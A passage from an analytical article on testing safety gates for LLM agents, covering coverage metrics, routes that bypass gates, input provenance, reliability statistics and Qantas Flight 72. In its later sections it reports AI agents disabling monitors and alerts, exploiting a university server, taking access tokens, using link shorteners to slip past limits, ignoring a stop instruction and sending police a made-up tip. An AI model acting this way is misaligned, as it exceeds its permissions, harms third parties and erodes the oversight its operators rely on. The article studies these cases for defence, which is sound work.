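Tests covered every outcome of about a quarter of the 700 decisions in the sample. They fully covered 15 of the 30 policy guards, helped by tests that replace the policy with a stand-in. Size and threshold checks, the same type as the refund kernel's `amount > 500`, had the lowest rate of any type of check, at about 19%. In error-recovery code, tests fully covered 9 of 51 decisions, or about 18%.

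Xiong and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to how hard it is to set up a realistic situation. A test of code deep in the harness may need a model reply with all the right fields, a plausible history of earlier tool calls and several components in matching states. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable tools for this, including scripted fake models and small local servers that imitate outside services. OpenClaw's developers also used many stand-ins, but assembled them case by case.

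### Coverage or realistic set-ups

The researchers then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for LLM-dependent code that existing tests do not reach. They instruct the model to respect "contracts", meaning the data formats, earlier steps and order of calls that the real harness relies on. The model can also look up definitions in the agent's code, for example to find which fields a tool call must have.

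To see whether the tests detected real faults, the researchers collected 250 past bugs that the agents' own tests had missed. They told each tool which function or class to test, but not what was wrong with it. A test counted only if it failed on the old version, passed on the corrected one and, on inspection, had exposed the same bug. They also ran HarnessTester without its support for contracts:

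| Tool | Average gain in branch coverage | Past bugs detected |
|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 25 points | 43 |
| HarnessTester without contract support | about 13 points | 15 |
| Best rival tool | about 14 points | 2 |

Contract support roughly doubled the gain in coverage and almost tripled the number of bugs detected. Because both rose together, this comparison cannot separate the effect of coverage from that of realistic set-ups. In the other two rows, the reduced HarnessTester detected 15 bugs and the best rival detected 2, although they gained about the same coverage. Something besides coverage must account for most of that difference. One possibility is that the rivals treated the buggy behaviour as correct, like the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

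The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured coverage and past bugs in separate runs, and the rival tool with the highest coverage differed between agents. HarnessTester also missed 207 of the 250 bugs, even though it had information about where to look. The bugs were difficult by design, since the developers' tests had missed all of them.

The researchers next ran HarnessTester on current versions of the agents, targeting 100 functions in each codebase. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of those by the time the paper appeared. The whole search cost about $82 in model fees.

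One of the new bugs shows why realistic inputs matter. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, saves a history of its actions and is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets first. The removal code handled text, dictionaries and simple lists, but it left a list inside another list unchanged. HarnessTester created a valid action with a secret in a nested list, saved the history and found the secret still in the file. A list containing a number would have taken the same path through the code, so a test could have covered that path without exposing the leak. Neither the reduced version of HarnessTester nor the best competing tool for Python found the bug.

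Realistic set-ups therefore seem to be a large part of why tests with higher coverage find more faults. They raise coverage, and they also supply the kinds of values that make faulty code fail.

### Low coverage and high coverage

Low coverage reveals untested code by definition, and the evidence from agents shows that this is useful. It points developers to the code containing the 38% of mutants that no test ran. It can also reveal kinds of code that developers consistently undertest. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) found that tests in 27 long-established Java libraries covered error-handling code less well than the rest. The tests still detected 68% of the 12,331 faults that the researchers put into the error handling, so a gap in coverage is a reason to inspect the code but doesn't prove that it is broken.

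The claim that high coverage predicts few remaining faults has much weaker support. Gren and Antinyan found only a slight difference between files with no coverage and files with full coverage. In *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026) measured JavaScript projects whose tests include comparisons with saved output. Median statement coverage was 86.7%, but the median mutation score was only 36.5%.

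These results do not settle the matter for safety kernels, where full coverage is cheap and the written policy determines the right answers. Researchers could settle it with a randomised experiment:

1. Programmers and language models write several hundred small kernels from a variety of written policies. The researchers leave in whatever mistakes they make.
2. The researchers randomly divide the kernels into three groups. All testers receive the policy and the same amount of time. One group works without a coverage report, another must reach 100% branch coverage, and the last receives a list of surviving mutants.
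3. The programmers fix every fault that the tests expose.
4. The researchers compare each repaired kernel with a reference version that they have proved correct, using a solver to find any input on which the two disagree.

The last step is possible only because kernels are small. In a large program, nobody knows how many faults remain. Giving every group equal time, instead of an equal number of tests, follows Chen and colleagues' advice to measure testing effort directly.

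If 30% of the kernels tested without a coverage report still allowed something the policy forbids, and the 100% target cut that to 15%, the researchers would need about 120 kernels per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also record the coverage each kernel reached in the group without a report. If kernels at 100% in that group had as many dangerous faults left as kernels at 85%, coverage would be a poor guide to safety, even if requiring 100% reduced the number of faults.

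The policies should include rules that programmers easily forget, such as a daily refund limit. An experiment with only mistyped rules would exaggerate the value of coverage, which cannot reveal a missing rule.

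## Whether a correct kernel makes the agent safe

The shop can still lose money even if every branch of `decide` has a test, the NaN fault is fixed and a solver has proved every rule. A payment may bypass the kernel, the policy may lack a necessary rule, or the kernel may apply a good rule to false information. None of these is a fault in `decide`, so a coverage figure or a proof about that function cannot reveal them. This is why Rushby's condition also covers what happens outside the kernel.

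### Actions that never reach the kernel

*One requirement, many failure paths*, a Microsoft blog post from August 2026, describes a demonstration agent that handles support requests for a bank. The written requirement was that nobody may read or change the data of a sensitive client, such as a VIP, without verified authorisation. For deposit accounts, a deterministic, tested gate on the server enforced this, and it automatically covered any account a new VIP opened. The developers later added services for loans, brokerage and client records, but none of them called the gate.

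Even 100% branch coverage of the gate would not have shown this, because the missing call belonged in the other services. The team found it with ASSERT, an open-source Microsoft tool that turns a written requirement into test conversations and runs them on the live agent. The requirement did not mention deposits, so the generated conversations covered all four kinds of record.

The team then compared three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts. The original broke the requirement in 8% of cases. A stricter prompt reduced this to 6%, and a general rule in code reduced it to 0%. No version mishandled legitimate requests. If the percentages are shares of all 72 prompts, the versions had about six, four and zero violations, so the stricter prompt improved the result by only about two cases. The test cases were synthetic, and Microsoft makes both ASSERT and the software that applied the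 rule. The company says the results do not show how common such failures are in real use. The mechanism is convincing even without the percentages, because a gate cannot stop a request that never reaches it.

The general rule checks the client's risk tier, a field that all four services attach to their records, rather than which service the request concerns. It still has gaps of the same kind. In the code that Microsoft printed, the rule for reading data applies only to listed tools, so somebody has to add each new one. It also treats a record with no risk tier as "standard", so if the next service omits the field, its VIP records will go through. Denying records that have no risk tier would make the rule fail-closed.

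An agent with a command line has many more ways around a gate. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. Five of them avoid every control placed above the operating system:

- A tool reads a file or opens a connection directly, as part of its own code.
- The agent contacts a helper program on the same machine, which acts for it.
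- The agent hands a task to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A program that the agent started keeps running after the tool call has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back into the harness.

The researchers measured what real controls miss by replaying the same 15 actions with different controls in place and comparing each control's log with the record of a separate sensor in the operating system. In one set-up, the harness checked its own tool calls and a gateway added a second check. All seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and starting programs, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control inside the operating system, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Together, the two set-ups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

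The 15 actions used only four of the routes, so the other routes on the list are based on analysis. An action counts as "checked" if it reached a control, even if the control's decision was wrong.

Defenders of kernels answer that engineers can close these routes instead of trusting every developer to remember the check. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, recommends putting the check in the function that touches the resource. At the bank, that would be the function that fetches a client's record, and every new service that used it would run the check. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes having the operating system refuse any network connection that does not go through the gate. This covers emails and payments, which leave over the network, but files and programs on the same machine need further restrictions. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts a program's requests to the operating system before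 they take effect, so it can block one harmful step inside a tool and let the harmless ones continue. A fixed profile settles the common requests, but a language model decides the others, so only the fixed part is a safety kernel.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a tool the agent can call needs a check where it runs. Removing the tool from the list that the model sees is not enough, because the agent may still be able to call it. For the shop, the most useful step is probably to keep the payment provider's key in a separate service that issues a refund only after the kernel has allowed it. The agent then has no key to use if it finds another route to the provider.

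The agent must also be unable to change the kernel or switch it off. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had suppressed security alerts and another had removed a safety monitor during coding tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Rules that are missing or wrong

Now suppose every payment does pass through the kernel. A manipulated agent proposes ten refunds of 400 within an hour, each to a different customer on file with a low score. The kernel allows all ten, and 4,000 leaves the shop without review. Each decision is correct because the policy limits single refunds but not their total. A daily limit per customer would not help, since no customer receives more than one refund.

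The missing rule is easy to write. The harness passes the total paid in the last hour to the kernel as a fifth input, `hour_total`, and the kernel gets one more line:

```python
    if hour_total + amount > 2000:                return "escalate"
```

The first five refunds bring the total to exactly 2,000 and go through. The sixth would bring it to 2,400, so it goes to a human. The kernel is as easy to test as before, but the shop now has to keep the total correct. If the total is 1,800 and two refunds of 150 arrive at the same moment, the kernel may check both against 1,800 and allow both, bringing the total to 2,100. To prevent this, the harness has to check the limit and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Running several copies of the kernel causes a similar problem, and *ZeroGate* (2026) warns that giving each one its own copy of a database cannot enforce a shared quota.

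A system needs a record of actions that were harmless when they happened to enforce a rule about totals. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends observing every step, including those the system would never block. After one of its models worked around a security scanner through steps that each looked acceptable, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt its safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions.

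Several agents can together exceed a limit that would stop one. If the shop's warehouse agent has its own kernel and its own hourly limit of 2,000, the two agents can pay out 4,000 between them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats the general problem mathematically. Agents that are safe in isolation may be unsafe as a group, because each can carry out a harmless-looking piece of a dangerous computation and pass on the result. A monitor that read everything would reduce this to the problem of watching a single agent, but the agents may belong to different companies, in which case nobody can run such a monitor.

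A rule can also be wrong from the start or become wrong when the business changes. If the shop begins to sell abroad, `amount > 500` treats 500 yen and 500 pounds as the same amount. The tests and proofs still pass because they are based on a policy that doesn't mention currency.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested incomplete rules on collections of example actions. Rules that looked for patterns in each action's text missed 13.4% of the actions labelled "block", and one language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would miss only about 1.4% of these actions (0.134 × 0.105). Multiplying the miss rates in this way was accurate for one kind of pair of checks but not for another, so a team that adds a second check has to measure the two together. The examples did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, which would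 probably make the rules miss more.

Whole-agent tests such as SafeAudit look for missing rules like these. But once someone notices a gap, the fix usually goes into the kernel, where ordinary tests can show that the new line works.

### When the kernel receives false facts

Some developers let the model rate the risk of its own proposal, for instance in an extra field of the tool call. A manipulated model can rate a fraudulent refund 0.1. `decide` compares 0.1 with 0.8 and allows the payment, just as it allows the harmless refund in the tests.

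No better kernel could tell the two apart from those inputs. Let *s* be the harmless situation and *s*′ the fraudulent one, and let φ be the facts that reach the kernel. If

φ(*s*) = φ(*s*′)

then decide(φ(*s*)) = decide(φ(*s*′)), because the kernel is deterministic. The kernel can escalate both refunds or allow both, but it cannot allow only the harmless one. Improving the rules does not change this. The shop has to give the kernel a further fact that differs between the two cases, from a source the model does not control.

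The same problem arises when the model describes its own action. Suppose the agent can run any command and attaches a short label to each. If the kernel reads only the label, the model can write "check order status" on a command that makes a payment. The kernel has to check the command itself, and somebody has to write rules that recognise a payment in it. A refund tool that takes only one amount and one recipient is much easier to judge. Zhang applies the principle to data leaving the system by having the host software, not the model, establish who will receive the data and whether to trust them.

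Microsoft's second failure was of this type. Some users of the banking agent claimed an authority they had not proved and pressed the agent to act on it. Their requests were otherwise well formed, and no structured field separated them from legitimate ones, so a deterministic rule had nothing to compare. The original prompt already included an instruction that proving identity is not the same as having permission, and a keyword check backed it up.

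The team tried a stricter prompt and a separate classifier, a model that judges whether a request is coercive. On 120 new synthetic cases, both brought the violations down to 0%. They differed in how they treated legitimate requests:

| Version | Legitimate requests mishandled, for example by refusing them |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 27% |
| Stricter prompt | 47% |
| Classifier | 27% |

Adding the classifier thus did not increase the loss of legitimate work, though the original agent was already losing more than a quarter of it. Microsoft concludes that developers should use a rule when a field determines the answer and a classifier when none does. Both can feed the same gate, but they need different tests. Branch coverage can show that the gate denies a request the classifier has marked as coercive, but not that the classifier recognises coercion.

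Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes policy software that keeps no memory between calls. The harness must send the program a complete set of facts each time and then carry out its verdict. An error inside the program leads to a denial, but the program has the total of earlier refunds, or the email an amount came from, only if the harness sends that information.

### The defenders' evidence

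Deterministic gates also have experimental support. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that change engineering designs, such as the cooling plate of a battery. A gate decided whether each change could enter the official design. The full gate had engineering rules, such as one requiring that a change had its intended effect. A weaker configuration checked versions and kept unapproved changes separate, but lacked those rules.

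Each configuration faced 72 runs with Qwen3.6-35B, an open language model, while a simulator played the part of the design tools. The full gate blocked all 64 of the model's unsafe attempts. The weaker configuration blocked 12 of 28 and let 16 through. The runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Full gate | Weaker configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 54 | 52 |
| Hazardous change accepted | 0 | 16 |
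| Handed to a human | 18 | 4 |

The stronger rules did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Most runs that might have ended in a hazardous change went to a human instead.

These figures show that the full gate enforced its rules against a real model, but not that the rules covered every danger, because the same rules helped define which attempts counted as unsafe. In another test, the full gate accepted none of 29 prepared hazardous changes, but Wang and colleagues warn that this result is neither a detection rate for new faults nor a probability of safety.

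The researchers also tested what happens when facts are missing. The full gate puts a change on hold if it lacks a required fact. In one test, each of four facts had a 20% chance of being unavailable. The gate accepted no hazardous changes, but it held 55.5% of the sound ones until the facts came back. When the researchers made the gate treat unknown facts as satisfactory, it accepted 48 hazardous changes in 200 runs. Fail-closed rules therefore work as intended, but an unreliable data source can make them delay many sound changes.

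False information is more dangerous than missing information, as a further experiment with real design software showed. The gate was supposed to reject any change to a bracket that disturbed its mounting holes. The software had recorded that 18 brackets failed this requirement, but the adapter, the code that passed the records to the gate, always reported "MATCH", so all 18 entered the official design. In one, the centre of a hole lay about half a millimetre beyond the edge of the plate. A separate audit script passed 17 of the 18. After the researchers repaired the adapter and replayed the old records, the gate rejected all 18 and still accepted a sound bracket.

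No attacker was involved, and the rule did not need to change. A unit test that supplied "MISMATCH" to the gate by hand would have passed both before and after the repair. The evidence therefore supports a conditional version of the defenders' claim, that a correct kernel reliably prevents what its rules forbid if every action reaches it with accurate information.

### Testing the routes

To test the first part of that condition, the shop needs an inventory of every route by which money can leave. It is safer to start from the effect than from the agent's list of tools. The tester lists every account, key and service that can move money, then asks what the agent could use to reach each one. For the shop, the result might look like this:

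| Route | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Propose 600 to a known customer | A human receives the request and no payment goes out |
| Store credit, added later | Propose a credit of 600 | The same |
| Command line | Call the payment provider directly from the agent's account | The provider refuses the call |
| Scheduler | Schedule a payment of 600 and wait | No payment goes out |
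| Warehouse agent | Ask it to make the refund | The request reaches a kernel with the shared hourly total |

A tester can quickly check many tools at once by replacing `decide` with a stand-in that always returns "deny" and then trying every tool that can move money. Any payment that still goes out has bypassed the kernel. At Microsoft's bank, this test would have blocked requests about deposits, but requests about loans, brokerage and client records would have succeeded. If the test takes its list of tools from the running harness, it will also cover tools added later.

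The stand-in test cannot find routes outside the tool list, so *ZeroGate* recommends testing the live arrangement of programs and permissions. An operator tries to reach the protected service directly with the agent's real credentials, then stops the gate and checks that no other program can carry out the action. Running the kernel in a trial mode that only records its decisions helps find missing connections, but it cannot show that the kernel would have prevented anything. Any claim about coverage should exclude routes without a working check. ZeroGate's own research version does not meet this standard, because someone who holds its privileged token can still bypass the gate.

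The shop can also borrow Toyoda and colleagues' method and compare the kernel's log with a record that the agent cannot edit. Every payment in the provider's statement should match one "allow" from the kernel or one approval from a human. An unmatched payment points to a route that nobody listed. This check happens after the money has gone, so it limits the damage but does not prevent the first loss.

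Toyoda and colleagues also begin each measurement with an action that the policy must deny, and they continue only if the control refuses it and records the refusal. This prevents them from mistaking a control that has not started for one with poor coverage. In the shop, the same step would catch a kernel running with no rules.

### Testing where the inputs come from

Each input to the kernel needs a trusted source and a test that tries to supply it from somewhere else:

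| Input | Trusted source | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Action and amount | The exact call that the harness will carry out | Attach the label "check order status" to a refund of 600 |
| Risk score | The risk program | Put a score of 0.1 in the model's tool call |
| Recipient on file | Records that the agent cannot edit | Have the agent add a stranger to the records, then propose a refund |
| Hourly total | The payment provider's records | Propose two refunds at the same moment, just below the limit |
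| Human approval | The approval system | Write "already approved by the manager" in a customer's email |

In the first test, the kernel should escalate despite the label. In the second, it should use the real score, not the model's. The third checks for two permitted actions that are dangerous together. If the agent is allowed to edit customer records, a recipient's presence on file proves nothing about them.

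Checking the format of an input does not answer these questions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, notes that a tool call can have all the right names and types even when an attacker chose its values. He proposes this rule:

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*

Text that an attacker could have written, such as an email, cannot directly fill a field that controls an action, such as the recipient. Trusted code must first extract a value from the text, check it and release it for that one field. The word "approved" in an email can appear in a note to the reviewer, but it can never fill the approval field. The system rejects any call that contains a value of unknown origin.

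The rule also covers fields that an attacker influences without supplying the value. For example, an attacker's email might persuade the agent to refund the wrong customer when two are on file. The field naming the recipient still counts as the attacker's because the email led to that choice, even though the name comes from the shop's own records. In 400 trials with a coding agent, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks.

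Cruder filters block more legitimate requests. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a test in which attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time without a defence. Blocking privileged requests according to the label on their source reduced this to 0%, but it also blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user or a tool. A shop with such a filter would refuse every refund a customer requested. A narrower design would take only the order number from the customer's message. Trusted code would then check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and fill in the recipient and the price paid from the shop's records.

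## What passed tests show about inputs nobody anticipated

A tester's list of routes and input sources contains only what somebody thought of. The shop also wants to know how often its agent will go wrong on requests that nobody foresaw, but it can't work that out from branch coverage, which measures only the share of the code's branches that the tests ran. The failure rate is a share of real requests, so it depends on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs a system receives in real use.

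The eight tests cover every branch no matter how often refunds arrive with a score of NaN, but the effect of the NaN fault depends on how often they do. If one refund in 50 has such a score, the kernel may wrongly allow as many as one refund in 50. If one in a million does, the fault may never matter.

### How many clean trials it takes

To estimate a failure rate, the shop has to draw requests at random from the operational profile and check what the agent does with each. Suppose every request has the same probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that *n* requests in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance would be tiny for some value of *p*, a clean run is good evidence that the real rate is lower. For a confidence level *C*, the shop sets the chance equal to 1 − *C*:

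(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, this works out as follows:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rates they rule out |
|---|---|
| 8 | above about 31% |
| 72 | above about 4% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 or more |

The confidence level describes the method. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 5% of runs of 2,995 trials would have no failures. For a small failure rate *p*, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

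Microsoft's 0% on 72 prompts is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 4%, even if real customers' prompts resembled the generated ones. The kernel's eight tests don't support even the 31% in the first row, because a tester picked them by hand.

If one trial fails, the shop would need about 4,740 trials in total to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it then repairs the fault, it has to start counting again because the repaired agent is a different agent.

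Bhardwaj puts the cost of one complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15. At that price, 2,995 trials would cost roughly $15,000 to $45,000, and 29,956 would cost about ten times as much.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Most agents fail some of their trials, so a tester needs a rule for results that are neither clean nor hopeless. In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj has the tester choose a minimum pass rate θ and calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true pass rates that fit the results reasonably well. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above θ, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With *r* as the observed pass rate and *z* = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

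(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Bhardwaj's example is an agent that passes 90% of its trials when the minimum is 85%:

| Trials | Passed | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |

A script that only compared 90% with 85% would have reported a pass after 50 trials, even though the true rate could have been 79%.

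The tester can save money by checking the evidence after every trial and stopping once it is strong enough. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a pass rate of 90% has dropped to 80%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. A fixed-length test needs about 100 trials. The sequential test that Bhardwaj adapts needs about 54 on average, whether or not the rate has dropped.

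A minimum of 85% might be enough for sorting support tickets. For payments to strangers, the shop would want something like 99.9%, which requires 3,838 trials without a failure under Bhardwaj's rule. This is more than the 2,995 above, mainly because the interval also allows for error in the other direction.

### One failure in a billion

Aircraft and nuclear plants need far lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such rates by testing. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy fails about once every 10 billion hours, so a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

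They also considered getting around this by repairing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the trend in the failure rate. In an experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

The other is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is tiny. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A tester could easily miss this in more reliable programs. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester will probably see no joint failure in a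 century of testing.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. The refund kernel is such a system. At a million calls per second, the 3 billion trials needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take 50 minutes.

The shop would need 3 billion refunds to test and a way to work out the right answer to each. If it has records of 30,000 past refunds, replaying them 100,000 times gives it 3 billion runs but only 30,000 independent trials, enough to support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 10,000. A proof about `decide` needs no sample of refunds, so it is the more promising way to show very low failure rates for the kernel's own logic.

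Thirty years of work on software reliability has not removed the limit on how much reliability can be claimed for a whole system. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels that can be justified scientifically are relatively modest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

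### When the bound stops holding

The calculation assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the trials and that *p* stays the same. Both assumptions can easily be false for an agent.

The mix of requests shifts when the shop opens in a new country or runs a sale. Let *w* be the share of requests of a kind that never occurred in the trials. In the worst case the agent gets all of these wrong, so the new failure rate could be as high as

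(1 − *w*)*p* + *w*

With *p* = 0.1% and *w* = 5%, that is 5.1%, about fifty times the rate the trials supported.

An attacker's requests don't come from the same mix as ordinary customers' requests. If one phrasing in 10,000 makes the agent pay a stranger, an attacker who tries 10,000 random phrasings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time. The failure rate observed on ordinary requests, even if it is zero, doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed.

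The model can also change without notice. Bhardwaj gives the example of a hypothetical agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right team on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the provider replaced the model in between. Monday's trials were sound, but they tested the agent with the old model. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that varies over time requires even more testing than a constant one.

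A model may also behave differently because of what it thinks the test is about. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised its success rate substantially, and naming the wrong purpose lowered it.

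So a test can overstate or understate the failure rate, depending on what the model guesses, but it may still rank models correctly. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Such tests are therefore more useful for choosing between two models than for estimating *p*.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched its nose down without any command from the pilots. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), describes how false sensor readings got past the software's defence against them.

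The aircraft had three units that measured, among other things, the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One unit began to send occasional wild values, probably because it was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The flight-control computers could cope with a single spike by using a remembered value for 1.2 seconds and then taking a fresh reading. But if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they could accept it as genuine. The wing then appeared to be at a dangerously steep angle, and the computers pushed the nose down.

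Airbus's safety assessment had listed this danger, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, and set a target of less than once in a billion flight hours. The engineers identified one way it could happen, if two units gave wrong values at the same moment, and calculated that this was rare enough. They also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. Nobody thought of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any, and the supplier's list of possible failures did not include this one.

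Airbus had classified the code as critical, so it had to meet Level 1 of DO-178A, the strictest of three levels in the 1985 edition of the aviation guidance. That requirement doesn't show what share of the code's branches the tests had run, so the accident is weak evidence about coverage. Higher coverage probably wouldn't have helped. A test with one spike can run both the code that starts the 1.2-second period and the code that ends it, but the fault appears only when a second spike comes at a particular time.

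DO-178A itself warned that careful software development might not be enough for fly-by-wire aircraft, which need other protections built into the system. Airbus told the investigators that testing every combination of inputs to a system this complex was impractical.

Experience in service had not exposed the fault either. The A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, and this was the only such event. If it had never happened, 28 million hours without one would have supported only the claim that the rate was below about one in 9 million hours. That bound is more than a hundred times too weak to show that Airbus met its target. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one of the three units cannot affect it, according to ATSB (2011). The redesign therefore also covers patterns of spikes that nobody has yet seen.

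### Agents that work around an obstacle

The flight-control computers did exactly what their designers had told them to do in a situation the designers had missed. An agent can also invent a response. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did on real websites when it could not finish a task in the intended way. The company characterises most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cases included these:

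- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the last step of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.
- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and used them to query data that the public normally has to pay for.
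- Several models used link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses in their own tools.

The last case is the closest to a safety kernel. A length limit is a single comparison, and two tests cover both of its outcomes. Anthropic had set the limit to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. A shortened address passes the limit and still leads to the long address, so the check can give the right answer every time and still fail to block those actions.

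In another case, Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company still cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and is repairing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Anthropic also tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, and they stopped every one. This is a sensible regression test, but the next model that meets an obstacle may find a workaround that isn't among those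 cases.

### Defaults for the unforeseen

The instructions in the Philadelphia case listed forbidden actions, so they permitted anything their author forgot. A list of allowed actions has the opposite weakness, since it forbids anything its author forgot. If the task had permitted only reading pages, Claude would not have been allowed to submit a form, even if nobody had thought of police tips. A kernel outside the model would still have to enforce the list, because Haiku 4.5 submitted the other form despite an instruction to stop.

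The refund kernel already has an allowed list of actions, but everything after that line works like a forbidden list. The programmer can turn this around:

```python
def decide(action, score, amount, recipient):
    if action not in ALLOWED:
        return "deny"
    if (recipient in KNOWN and score is not None
            and 0 < amount <= 500 and 0 <= score < 0.8):
        return "allow"
    return "escalate"
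```

All eight tests still pass. The new version also escalates a score of NaN, an amount of NaN, a refund of −40 and a score of −3, because none of them meets the conditions for "allow". The programmer did not have to think of these cases individually. If the amount arrives as text, the comparison crashes, and a fail-closed harness holds the refund.

This safer kernel is easier to cover because it has only two decisions. Three tests reach all four outcomes: one with a forbidden action, one with a harmless refund and one with any refund that needs review. A team that cared only about the coverage percentage could drop five of its eight tests. MC/DC would require at least seven tests for the long decision alone, so this stricter measure is more useful here than it was for the original kernel.

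The new default doesn't help if the programmer forgot a condition. Without `recipient in KNOWN`, strangers would still get money, and a series of small refunds still passes. An allowed list can also be too coarse. If an agent has permission to use the university's analysis tool, a list of permitted sites won't stop it from exploiting a script on the same server, so the list has to name operations as well as sites.

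Fail-closed rules also send more work to humans, so a shop whose risk program often returns NaN should repair that program.

Anthropic uses a similar response for a danger that is harder to put into rules. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task matters because a persistent agent might otherwise try to get around the block. But the classifier can only block attempts it detects, and it may miss an unfamiliar kind.

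### Searching before release and watching afterwards

Fuzzing can find an input that nobody foresaw if someone has stated what must never happen. For Flight 72, the rule would have been that no sequence of readings from one unit can push the nose down. A fuzzer could then have varied the number, size and timing of the spikes. For the shop, it could generate sequences of refunds with random amounts and intervals, and check that the hourly total never exceeds 2,000 without a review.

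A fuzzer generates strange inputs by design, so the zero-failure bound does not apply to its results. Half a billion fuzzed inputs without a failure do not show that the failure rate among real customers is below 1 in 170 million. No search of an agent's behaviour can be complete, either. Chen and colleagues do not claim that SafeAudit is complete, because the space of possible unsafe interactions is unbounded, and further searching in their experiments kept finding uncovered cases.

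OpenAI likewise accepts that it cannot put a model in every possible situation. It runs fixed tests for known problems, observes real use, and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour.

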